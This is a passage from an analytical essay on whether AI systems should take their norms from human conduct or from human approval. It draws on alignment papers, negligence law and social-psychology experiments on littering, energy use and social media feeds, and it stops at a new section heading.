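Scharding and Warren have good support for this claim, but weaker support for their further claim that good behaviour copied from others will not last. One of their main examples is a Chinese workplace where images of golden coins on the floor, a symbol of luck, discouraged littering until the researchers removed them. But the coins gave workers no information about what their colleagues did, so the result is weak evidence about copying.

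Scharding and Warren's argument is also a problem for defenders of approval, because they count approval as descriptive too. A letter telling late taxpayers that nine out of ten people think everyone should pay on time reports an attitude, just as a letter saying that nine out of ten do pay on time reports a behaviour. A prescriptive norm, in their sense, needs a justification that depends on neither, such as an ethical theory or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. By that standard, neither common conduct nor common approval establishes what is right for an AI system to do.

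Approval does have the more modest advantage of including a community's criticism of its own habits. A town where people litter but disapprove of littering already has a reason to improve, which a system that learned only from their conduct would miss. Approval can also reveal compromises that nobody's conduct shows. Suppose half of a group ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Everyone picks A or C, so B never appears in a record of choices, although it is everybody's second choice and might be the easiest to live with. Leibo and colleagues use a case like this to explain how a learner can become polarised, since people usually mention only their favourite option ("this is how we do it around here") and not their full ranking. Asking people how much they approve of each option would reveal B as a possible compromise.

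Still, the quality of recorded approval depends on the people who supply it. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a system that learns its norms purely from data will learn good ones only if the data happen to be good. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, was calling feminism a "cancer" within a day, and Microsoft withdrew it. Olson argues that removing the worst messages would not fix the underlying problem, because the same system would have learned the opposite views just as readily from other people. He makes the same criticism of Delphi, the model of moral judgements discussed earlier, so it applies to recorded approval as well as to imitated speech.

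Olson wants designers to add a few moral axioms, such as a rule against harming others, that no amount of data can overturn. The system would still learn conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, from data. He proposes a test adapted from questionnaires in developmental psychology. Researchers would train a system on ordinary judgements and then on a second set with the judgements reversed. A well-grounded system should reverse its judgement about wearing suits but not about hitting people with a bat.

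Olson presents this as a proposal, without results, and raises the main objection himself. Someone has to write the axioms, so the system may only replace the crowd's authority with that of its designers. He replies that very abstract axioms depend less on any one society. That helps, but abstract axioms are also harder to apply, because the system still has to learn from people what counts as harm.

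### Axioms instead of observation

The most general attack on learning from people comes from statistics. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, describe alignment as any process that changes a model's parameters θ while taking account of the distance

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖,

where ω is the target and the functions f and g put the model and the target into a common space, so that one can compare them. Alignment is empirical if ω consists of observed human behaviour, and prescriptive if ω results from axioms fixed in advance. It is forward if it happens in training, before people use the model, and backward if it changes a trained model during or after deployment. This gives four combinations, and Rodemann and colleagues oppose only one of them.

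| | Empirical | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Against (e.g. RLHF) | For (e.g. written principles, rule-based rewards) |
| Backward | For (e.g. people inspect how a finished model decides and correct it) | For (e.g. fixed rules for how a finished model generates text) |

They object to forward empirical alignment because it builds the flaws of the human data into the model, where nobody can separate them from everything else it has learned. They list several kinds of flaw:

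- **Unrepresentative people.** The list from which researchers draw their sample may not match the population they care about, the sample may be unlucky, and people who refuse to take part often differ from those who agree.
- **Poor measurement.** A question may not capture the concept behind it, respondents skip sensitive questions or answer in biased ways, and important causes may be missing from the data, which can make age or sex look more influential than it is.
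- **Selective inference.** Developers may use the same observations to choose the target and to fit the model to it, which makes the fit look better than it is.
- **Reflexivity.** People react to the systems that learn from them. For example, a chatbot's earlier answers can change what its users regard as a good answer.
- **Causal misrepresentation.** A model can mistake a correlation in the data for a cause.

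More data reduces sampling error but not the other problems, which affect both records of conduct and surveys of approval.

Rodemann and colleagues use the example of transitivity, the axiom that if you prefer x to y and y to z, you should prefer x to z. People accept this principle but still violate it when they face many options, so a system that imitated their choices would copy their inconsistency. One remedy is to ask people to compare options in pairs, work out after each answer what else follows by transitivity, and never ask about those pairs. This guarantees a consistent ranking. However, an axiom like this limits only the form of a person's preferences, so a consistent ranking can still put cruelty at the top.

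A prescriptive target in this sense therefore differs from an injunctive norm. Rodemann and colleagues count RLHF as empirical because researchers observe a rater's choice between two answers, even if the rater is expressing approval. Yet they list Delphi among the prescriptive approaches, although its data are also people's judgements. In effect, they treat approval as behaviour when a person expresses it by choosing and as a principle when someone writes it down as a rule. Their case against observation applies to both forms of approval.

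Their own experiment illustrates how hard it is to do without approval. It compares two methods of generating text from the same model, GPT2-XL: DoubleExp and contrastive search. MAUVE, a conduct-based score, measures how closely the output resembles text that people wrote. QText combines coherence and variety, which the researchers chose in advance as marks of good text. DoubleExp scored higher on MAUVE (87.2 against 82.8), but contrastive search scored higher on QText (89.7 against 82.2). Human evaluators also favoured contrastive search, with 66% preferring it for coherence and 59% for fluency.

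Rodemann and colleagues take this as support for the prescriptive score. But the judges were human readers, and their preferences are also observations. The result is better evidence that people can approve of text that differs from what people typically write. The experiment used one model from 2019, so the size of the gap may be different in newer systems.

They also point to Go, where AlphaGo Zero, a program trained without any human games, surpassed an earlier version that had learned from them. Anchoring the program to human conduct would have given almost no weight to many of its best moves. But Go's rules determine the winner regardless of anyone's opinion, and few social situations have rules like that.

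### A floor that local norms cannot lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that everyday assistants can have something like a score. They propose competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, as the objective, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. The system may not break a constraint to serve the objective, but it can always refuse a request. For example, a patient who hears an exaggerated account of a drug's benefits may take the drug more reliably and recover sooner. A system judged only by outcomes would learn to exaggerate, but this proposal forbids it from doing so, however much the patient would benefit.

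Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan want systems to adapt to local people by following conventions on matters such as date formats and politeness, and by respecting real disagreements about values, such as how much weight career advice should give to family duties.

The floor overrides both local conduct and local approval. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2019 Transparency International survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections (wasta) to get public services. They also cite the World Values Survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. A system that followed either local conduct or local approval might help users arrange favours and informal payments. Kazeev and Phan regard these attitudes as sensible responses to corrupt institutions. But the attitudes also keep the institutions going, and an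 assistant that drafted advice on bribery would strengthen them.

Their evidence is weaker where they do not distinguish descriptive norms from injunctive ones. Under a heading about values that majorities hold, they report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through wasta. That is a belief about what others do, and someone who hated the practice would give the same answer.

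Their figures on the physical punishment of children also suggest that approval can be a better guide than conduct. UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but that only about 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The figures are not directly comparable, since one is a share of children and the other a share of adults, and a parent can find smacking acceptable without thinking it necessary. Still, a system that learned from what adults believe would probably recommend smacking less often than one that learned from what they do. Kazeev and Phan want children to have more protection than this, because in some countries most adults do think physical punishment is necessary.

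One objection is that the floor lacks democratic legitimacy, because people have a right to shape the norms that govern them. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a legitimate procedure does not guarantee a good norm. They add that "aligned with people's preferences" in practice means aligned with the preferences of whichever raters a company hired, whereas people can challenge a published floor.

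The second point is a fair criticism of current practice, but the objection is about who may decide. The fact that majorities can be wrong does not give a company the right to decide for them. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing the floor in numbered versions that affected communities can contest. That would improve transparency, but unless someone outside the company can force a change, the public could complain but would have no say in the decision.

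Another objection is that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are themselves the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence belongs to a tradition, but they reply that each part of the floor has a benchmark other than popularity: accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, honesty against the probabilities the model itself assigns, and lawfulness against how predictably and evenly officials apply rules. The accepted role of women has no such benchmark, so a system could only learn it by adding up opinions.

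The reply is most convincing for accuracy, since whether a vaccine works doesn't depend on local opinion. It is less convincing for competence, because someone must first choose which results count, and Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user or, where the goal is disputed, to local values. It is least convincing for lawfulness, which they define as the predictable application of rules, because officials can apply an unjust law predictably. Kazeev and Phan note that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. Nothing in accuracy, honesty or predictable rules clearly forbids an assistant from helping to enforce those laws, so the floor seems to exclude less than they suggest.

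The justification for the floor also relies on approval. Kazeev and Phan say that these goals are already broadly accepted across cultures and express what people aspire to on reflection. A system could check its facts without consulting anyone's opinion, but the decision to put accuracy above comfort depends on the claim that people, on reflection, want that priority.

### Sanctions as evidence of a norm

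Some researchers identify norms by how people react to one another. Leibo and colleagues call choosing one action over another in a given context normative when a widespread convention of approval or disapproval favours that choice. "Widespread" means that strangers across a society share the convention, which distinguishes norms from the habits of a family or a group of friends. A sanction need not reach the person it concerns. Someone who hears their friends complain about a queue-jumper learns the norm without having jumped a queue.

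On this definition, the invented survey of pedestrians does not establish a norm against crossing on red, because the 80 of 100 who disapprove might never frown, complain or gossip about it. There is a norm if people regularly tell each other off for crossing and everyone recognises why, even if most people still cross. This partly answers the worry about hypocrisy, because telling off a stranger takes more effort than ticking a box. But the theory explains how norms work, not whether they are good, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the same mechanisms can stabilise bad behaviour.

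In the talk *Alignment is social* (2025), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield draws a practical conclusion from a similar view. She argues that developers should build systems that can enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts, as a person can, rather than extract preferences from individuals and build them into a model. In her view, a newcomer learns more by watching what people punish and which authorities they consult first than by watching whether people comply, which is the focus of many models of norms. An authority might be a supreme court or a group of elders, and it holds its position because everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

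Hadfield's argument is strongest for what she calls silly rules, which have arbitrary content and no direct effect on anyone's welfare but help to keep a group's system of norms working. Nobody could deduce such a rule from general principles, and she criticises training a model on a written constitution for the same reason. Phrases such as "due process" are deliberately open. In human societies, courts with rules of evidence and procedure decide what they mean, so a constitution without such courts leaves the hard cases undecided.

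Her group is testing whether AI agents that pay special attention to punishment learn a community's rules faster than agents that do not, which she treats in the talk as an open question. One difficulty with learning from punishment is that some norms never produce a visible punishment. Another is that sanctions come from whoever has the power to impose them, so a system that learned from punishment in a bullying workplace would learn to keep quiet.

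### Standards that people could agree on

Kazeev and Phan contrast their floor with a contractualist proposal that Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025). As Kazeev and Phan summarise it, AI systems should follow standards that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated, instead of trying to match people's preferences. The standards would depend on the system's role. People might agree, for instance, that a system managing an electricity grid must treat households fairly, and that a personal assistant must protect its user's privacy.

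Negotiation differs from both descriptive and injunctive norms. A survey of approval records what people think now, individually and often without having heard the other side, whereas negotiators must give reasons that others can accept. An employer and a job applicant may have opposite preferences about a hiring system and still agree that it should explain its rejections.

It is hard to say what counts as agreement. If a majority is enough, 60% of the parties can agree to exploit the other 40%, but if everyone must consent, there may be no standards. Contractualist philosophers usually answer that a standard is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it, which protects the 40% but leaves open what is reasonable. Kazeev and Phan object that parties who accept corruption or discrimination may write it into the agreement. This is a strong objection to actual bargaining but a weaker one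 to the philosophers' version, because there the victims could reasonably refuse. However, nobody can record a hypothetical agreement, so a developer would have to approximate it, for example by asking people for their judgements after a structured discussion. The result would still be approval data, though probably better informed than usual.

### Custom in negligence law

Courts have long had to decide how much common practice should count. In negligence cases, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and defendants often answer that they did what everyone in their trade does. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs lost their barges, which were carrying coal, in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter.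 Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, although a suitable set was cheap.

The court held the owners liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually common care, but wrote that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Since then, American courts have generally treated custom as evidence of due care, but not conclusive evidence. Following custom helps a defendant, and a defendant who departs from it is expected to explain why.

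This arrangement keeps most of the value of looking at conduct. Judges and jurors usually know less about tugboats than tug owners do, so they start from what the trade does, but the final judgement belongs to people outside the trade, who have not got used to its shortcuts. At NASA, a review by outsiders might have stopped the drift that insiders had come to accept. Custom gets more weight when outsiders are less able to judge the work. In medical cases, American courts have traditionally let the profession's own custom define the standard, because jurors are poorly placed to evaluate a surgeon's decisions.

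The analogy with AI is limited because a court examines one accident afterwards, with evidence about what a precaution would have cost. An AI system has to judge in advance whether a common practice is bad, and it may do so millions of times before anyone reviews the result. The legal approach would therefore suit an AI system best if the system could refer doubtful cases to a person.

### What the laboratories' specifications describe

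The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then adjust for the ways in which an AI differs from a person. This exemplary agent is near the peak of Jackson's curve of approval, not merely within the range that people tolerate. Anthropic's staff based the description on their own judgement, however, and not on a survey of any profession.

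The same document also gives some weight to conduct. It allows Claude to reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but sets a strong default towards acting in conventional, expected ways. This resembles the argument from predictability, and the default also guards against clever reasoning that leads to harm.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely less on an imagined person. They rank the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users in a chain of command, and illustrate their principles with examples of better and worse replies. They still set a standard above typical behaviour. For instance, they tell the assistant not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them, although Kazeev and Phan point out that people reward agreement more consistently than correction.

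Both documents set a higher standard than the behaviour of an average person. But both companies apply their standards to models that first learned to predict ordinary human writing, so what people typically write is still the starting point.

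## Experiments on people when the two norms disagree

The arguments for conduct and for approval treat the two as separate options for a designer. Psychologists have tested how separate they are for people by creating situations where what others do conflicts with what others approve of.

### Litter in a parking garage

The best-known of these experiments are about littering, which many people do even though most disapprove of it. In the first of five studies, Cialdini and colleagues watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital parking garage. Each driver found a large handbill about road safety under the windscreen wiper and, with no bins nearby, had to drop it or take it away in the car. The researchers covered the garage floor with litter for some two-hour periods and cleaned it for others. On the way to the car, each person passed an actor, who either walked by or dropped a handbill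 on the floor.

The floor showed people what others did there, and the dropped handbill drew their attention to it. Cialdini and colleagues predicted that this attention would strengthen whatever the floor suggested. Seeing someone litter should therefore increase littering in a dirty garage but reduce it in a clean one. The shares of drivers who dropped their own handbill fit the prediction:

| Garage floor | Actor walked by | Actor dropped a handbill |
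|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |

The fall in the clean garage is the more informative result, because people who were only imitating the actor would have littered more in both settings. But the groups were small, and 6% is only two drivers out of about 30. Neither the fall from 14% to 6% nor the rise from 32% to 54% was statistically significant on its own, so chance could easily produce differences of that size. The interaction between the floor and the actor was significant. The state of the floor made a difference of 48 percentage points when the actor littered, but only 18 when the actor walked by. *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, overstates the original paper's finding about the actor by reporting that the floor and the actor both had significant effects.

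Cialdini and colleagues looked for the same fall in littering in two other places. At an amusement park, 18% of visitors littered on a clean path and 10% on a path with a single handbill, again not a significant difference. About 40% littered when there were eight or sixteen handbills. In a women's dormitory with 484 residents, littering fell significantly, from 10.7% to 3.6%, when a conspicuous piece of watermelon rind lay on an otherwise clean floor. However, Verdugo-Lauterio and colleagues describe a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which even one piece of litter could lead people to break the rule.

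In these three studies, only the descriptive norm varied. Cialdini and colleagues got the idea of putting the two norms in conflict by accident. One day the wind blew the litter in the garage into a neat line against a wall, and almost nobody littered, even after seeing the actor do it. They realised that the line looked as if someone had swept the floor, which is a sign of disapproval. In the fourth study, they either scattered the litter or swept it into three large piles. The piles showed both that people littered there and that someone disapproved.

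When the actor walked by, the piles made little difference, with 33% of people littering among scattered litter and 29% among the piles. When the actor dropped a handbill, the figures were 45% and 18%. Dropping the handbill drew attention to the same amount of litter in both settings, but people were less likely to add to it when the piles were there as a sign of disapproval.

People might also have littered less because they disliked someone who would litter right beside neat piles and did not want to resemble that person, so the fifth study removed the actor. Cialdini and colleagues left handbills with different messages on cars outside a library, and 10% of drivers dropped the one that asked them not to litter. The share rose to 15% for a message about recycling, 18% for turning off lights, 22% for voting and 25% for visiting an art museum, which involved no norm. More drivers dropped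 the handbill when its message was one that people associated less closely with littering.

Cialdini and colleagues think people follow whichever norm they are focused on, and warn against concluding that either kind is stronger in general. The researchers could not measure attention in a parking garage, though, and concede that a single piece of litter might have reminded people of the rule against littering instead of showing them that most others obeyed it.

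*The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* reports three later experiments that suggest a practical difference between the two norms. Drawing people's attention to disapproval of littering reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, but drawing their attention to what others did had a much less general effect. This makes sense, because drawing attention to what most people do can only help where they already behave well.

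### Electricity bills and a smiling face

Telling people what others commonly do can also make good behaviour worse. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left notices on their doors. Each notice gave the household's daily electricity use, the average for households in the neighbourhood, and tips for saving energy. On a random half of the notices, they also drew a smiling face if the household had used less than average or a frowning face if it had used more.

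Over the following week, daily use changed as follows, in kilowatt-hours:

| Household's earlier use | Average only | Average and a face |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | −1.22 | −1.72 |
| Below average | +0.89 | +0.24 |

Without the face, heavy users cut back but light users increased their use towards the average, so the two changes almost cancelled out. Weighted by the number of households in each group, the notice without a face saved about 0.05 kilowatt-hours per household per day, compared with about 0.62 for the notice with one. Over the next three weeks, light users who had seen only the average used about one kilowatt-hour a day more than at the start, while those whose notice also had a smiling face barely changed.

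Schultz and colleagues conclude that the sign of approval eliminated the increase. The size of these effects is hard to judge because every household received a notice. Households that use unusually little electricity in one fortnight tend to use more in the next, and unusually heavy users tend to use less, so some of the movement towards the average would have occurred without any notices.

Comparing the two halves of the sample avoids this problem, since it affects both equally. Schultz and colleagues instead compared each group of light users with its own earlier use, but their published figures allow a rough comparison between the groups. In the first week, the face made a difference of 0.65 kilowatt-hours a day among light users, with a standard error of about 0.45, so chance could explain it. Over the next three weeks the difference was 0.88, with a standard error of about 0.43, which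 is barely statistically significant. The smile probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than it seems when one group shows a significant increase and the other doesn't.

The face also came from a university research team, not from the neighbours. The experiment shows that a sign of approval can counteract information about what others do, but nobody had asked the neighbours what they approved of.

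### Dividing money

In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, used this game to compare the two kinds of expectation in Bicchieri's account of norms. They told the deciding players what others in that role did, or what others thought they ought to do, and this information pointed towards either fairness or selfishness.

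When the two norms conflicted, players' expectations about what others would do predicted how much they gave, while their expectations about what others would think right had no significant effect. For example, players who heard that most people favoured an equal split but few made one responded to what people did rather than what they favoured.

The published version, *Do the Right Thing* (2009), specifies that beliefs about what others think is right had no significant effect *after controlling for* beliefs about what others do. Hearing that most people favour sharing may lead a player to expect more sharing, and so to share more. Controlling for that expectation removes this indirect effect from the estimate. The result therefore shows that approval added little beyond its influence on what players expected others to do, not that it had no effect.

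Signs of disapproval reduced littering in the garage even though the floor was covered in litter, which seems to conflict with the dictator game results. The stakes may partly explain the difference, since taking a handbill home takes almost no effort, while a fair player in a dictator game gives up real money and may not want to be the only one who does.

Other research does not clearly show that one norm has more influence either. Verdugo-Lauterio and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 572 articles from 56 countries in which both norms influenced environmental behaviour about equally. NAAEE's research summary *Interplay of Social Norms Influences Action* describes a study in which people in the UK and China responded similarly when the two norms conflicted. Telling people what others approve of can even backfire. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd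 and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that people litter more in a dirty place with an anti-littering message than in one without. Perhaps the message makes them notice how many others have ignored it.

These experiments are evidence about what influences people, but they don't settle which norm an AI system should follow. Players may copy the stinginess of others because they would feel foolish giving more, a reason that may not apply to an AI system with no money of its own to lose.

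### Inferring one norm from the other

In Cialdini's theory, people follow each norm for a different reason, but Eriksson and Strimling (2015) point out that the reasons overlap. Avoiding disapproval is usually sensible, so what most people do is useful partly as evidence of what others will accept. For example, a guest who sees everyone at a dinner eating with their hands learns that doing so is practical and that nobody is likely to object.

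Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people strongly associated "common" with "moral" in the implicit association test, in which participants sort words into categories with two keys and respond faster when they associate the categories that share a key. In further experiments, participants tended to infer that common behaviour was right and that right behaviour was common, and they mixed up the two kinds of information when they tried to recall it. Hearing how common a behaviour was also influenced their own moral judgements.

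Deutchman and colleagues ran six studies, with 2,671 participants in total, in which people rated a behaviour, learned that either 20% or 80% of people did it, and then rated it again. After hearing 80%, participants thought that others approved of the behaviour more, judged it more moral and were more inclined to do it themselves. After hearing 20%, their ratings shifted the other way, but by less.

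Participants' beliefs about what other people consider moral changed more than their own moral views. That is reasonable, since how often people do something is better evidence of what they consider moral than of what is right. Participants changed their ratings more for fairness and conventions than for harming others or personal preferences, so people seem less willing to excuse harm because it is common. Deutchman and colleagues recruited participants online and asked them about short written descriptions, and they note that stated intentions may not match what people would do.

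When people judge what is normal, they combine the two norms. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television per day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. The first group put average viewing at four hours a day, while the third put normal viewing at about three. For 70% of the quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

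Bear and Knobe also estimated how much each judgement contributed. If two quantities had the same ideal but one had a 10% higher average, its normal amount was about 7% higher. If they had the same average but one had a 10% higher ideal, its normal amount was about 3% higher. The average therefore had roughly twice the influence of the ideal in this study. The ratio may not hold elsewhere, because Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

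Bear and Knobe found a similar mixture in how people use words such as "large" and in what they regard as a typical member of a category. In a final study, people who learned about an unfamiliar category combined information about what was common and what was good into one idea of what was normal.

### Two inferences about AI systems

None of these studies involved an AI system, so what follows for the choice of a reference distribution is inference.

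Asking people what is normal therefore does not measure either norm on its own. Suppose a company surveys pedestrians about whether it is normal to cross on red when the road is empty. Someone who thinks that most people cross but that nobody should will probably give an answer in between. The company's robot will then cross less often than people do if the company treats the answers as a record of conduct, and more often than people want if it treats them as a record of approval. *The Average Isn't Normal* (Knobe, 2022) argues that people ordinarily think of the normal in a way that includes value judgments, and that scientists' reliance on the average is what needs explaining. An analyst who reads "normal" as "average" is therefore likely to misread ordinary respondents. Language models trained on what people write may also mix the average with the ideal, and researchers have tested GPT-4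 for this.

Two separate questions would be better, one about how many people cross and one about whether crossing is acceptable. Respondents who know only one answer may still guess the other from it. For conduct, the company can avoid this by counting crossings instead of asking.

A widely used AI system that copies conduct may also change what people think others approve of. People would see the system's behaviour, treat it as a sign of what is common and infer that others accept it. In their newspaper column *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe write that people rarely stop to distinguish the typical from the acceptable, and urge them to guard against confusing the two. If developers later surveyed the same people to build an approval-based reference, the answers would partly reflect the earlier system. Such misjudgements can also persist, since pluralistic ignorance often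 begins when people mistake what others do for what others think.

How much a system changes the behaviour people see around them depends on how it copies. At the invented crossing, where 70% of pedestrians cross on red, suppose robots come to make up a fifth of those waiting. If each robot crosses on red 70% of the time, the overall share stays at 70%. If each robot always takes the most common action, the share rises to 76%. The effect can be larger where local habits differ from the data. In a stricter town where only 30% of people cross on red, robots that learned the 70% rate elsewhere would raise the share to 38%, and residents might conclude that their neighbours had become more relaxed about the rule. The electricity experiment suggests that the people who would then behave worse are those who currently behave better than average.

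An approval-based system would also have an influence. Robots that always waited would lower the share in the first town from 70% to 56%, which could make the rule against crossing look more widely accepted than it is. A designer who prefers that outcome still has to justify it, because the robots would be changing the community's norms as well as following them.

The least certain assumption is that people would treat a machine's behaviour as evidence about what people do. Participants in these studies learned what other humans did. Pedestrians who see a robot cross on red may think it is badly programmed and conclude nothing about their neighbours. The effect seems more likely when people can't tell that a machine is involved, as with an online review or email written by a language model. Researchers could test this by repeating Deutchman and colleagues' procedure, but telling some participants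 that 80% of people do something and others that 80% of AI systems do.

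## What behavioural logs record

A behavioural log is a record of actions made as they happen, such as clicks, purchases, vehicle speeds or pedestrians crossing on red. Logs are the obvious source for a reference based on conduct, because nobody has to remember or describe what they did. But an action enters a log only if someone had the chance to take it and a sensor or platform captured it, so a log can be inaccurate even about the conduct it covers.

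### From an opportunity to an entry

Suppose the company puts a camera above the crossing. For an entry to appear, a person first has to arrive while the light is red. They then cross or wait, depending on how long the light stays red, how large the fine is and whether a police officer is watching. Finally, the camera has to capture what they do, which it won't if they cross twenty metres up the road.

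Write n_i for the number of times person i arrives on red, p_i(a) for the probability that this person takes action a, and s(a) for the probability that the camera records action a when it happens. The share of action a in the log is then, on average, about

Σ_i n_i p_i(a) s(a) / Σ_b Σ_i n_i p_i(b) s(b),

where b runs over all the possible actions. People who arrive often count for more, and so do actions that are easy to see.

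In an invented group of 100 pedestrians, five arrive at a red light ten times a week and cross 90% of the time, while the other 95 arrive once a week and cross 30% of the time. The average person crosses 33% of the time, but 51% of the arrivals end in a crossing. If the camera fails to record half of the arrivals that end in a crossing, the recorded share drops to 34%. This is close to the average person's 33% only because the missing records happen to offset the extra weight given to frequent pedestrians, so a better camera would make the estimate less accurate.

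An approaching driver who wants to predict what the next pedestrian will do needs the 51% figure, while a designer who wants to know what community members commonly do needs the 33% figure, which counts each member once.

Heavy users have a large influence online too. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that posts about political opponents attracted more likes, shares and comments, but noted that they could not tell who was producing this engagement. The same totals could come from most users or from a small, very active minority.

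Behavioural logs capture less of what people refrain from doing than of what they do. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did on X (formerly Twitter) for 24 hours. They collected 31,536 post views from 1,023 people, but only 961 likes, reposts and replies that they could analyse, from 149 people. Someone who scrolls past an insulting post may disapprove of it, find it dull or not have read it. Unlike a dataset of likes alone, a log that includes views at least shows how often people could have reacted.

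People also hide what they expect others to punish. A company's records include only the false expense claims that an auditor caught, so a rule that employees mostly break in secret looks widely followed. Increased enforcement has the opposite effect. If the police double their patrols on one street, they will record more offences there even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

A platform's design determines which actions are possible. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write about 400 million posts a day on X, while a user reads only a few hundred. Ranking software picks those few hundred, so a click records a choice among posts the software had already selected. If developers then train the next version on those clicks, it partly learns the effects of the previous version.

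A reference built from a log therefore leans towards descriptive norms, especially the habits of the most active people and the acts that are easiest to record.

### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies have built large systems on this kind of conduct. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking software predicted ten types of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes, and prioritised tweets with high predictions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this ranking gave users the tweets they said they wanted.

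The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, as a chronological baseline. Each user then answered questions about the tweets from both feeds in random order, without being told which feed a tweet came from.

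The engagement-based feed contained more anger and hostility. The Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the paper gives these percentages for political tweets, based on the readers' own judgements:

| Political tweets that | Engagement-based feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| expressed hostility to the other political side | 46% | 38% |
| came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
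| came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

For each tweet, the researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the engagement-based feed slightly higher across all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but lower for political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. A designer who looked only at time spent would conclude that users preferred this feed, and would miss that they liked its political tweets less.

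Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. Nobody used this feed, and it was bound to do well on satisfaction because it was built from the satisfaction answers. It had less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

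The users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. This worked because they added their own judgement about what a feed should contain. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and a platform would choose from millions of tweets instead of 20.

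Ranking by stated preference might improve a feed, but stated preferences differ from injunctive norms. Users in the survey said what they wanted to be shown, whereas an injunctive norm concerns what people may post. A user can enjoy a cruel joke about the other party and still think nobody should make such jokes. Another user may have no interest in gardening photographs but no objection to them. The attacks that remained in the simulated feed fit this distinction, since people may want to read posts they would condemn if their opponents wrote them.

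In a later experiment, William Brady and colleagues did ask about norms. They randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed was engagement-based, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users by ranking very frequent posters and toxic posts lower. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

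People with the engagement-based feed also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The feed, which was trained on conduct, had made the community's injunctive norm harder for its members to see. But over two months, it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean to the left, and results on other platforms may differ.

"Engagement" combines actions that mean different things. Epstein and colleagues compared the personal values that X users reported, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's ranking favoured. Among Democrats it was 0.41 for reposts and 0.25 for likes, but −0.07 for replies.

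A likely reason is that people often reply to object. According to Epstein and colleagues, X's software gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If so, a user who tells someone off for a post may be causing the software to show them more posts like it. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, because replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, roughly 65 of the 961 events, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. But it suggests a second use for logs. Telling someone off is a sanction, so a designer who separates objections from other replies can learn from the same log what people disapprove of.

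### Votes as evidence of approval

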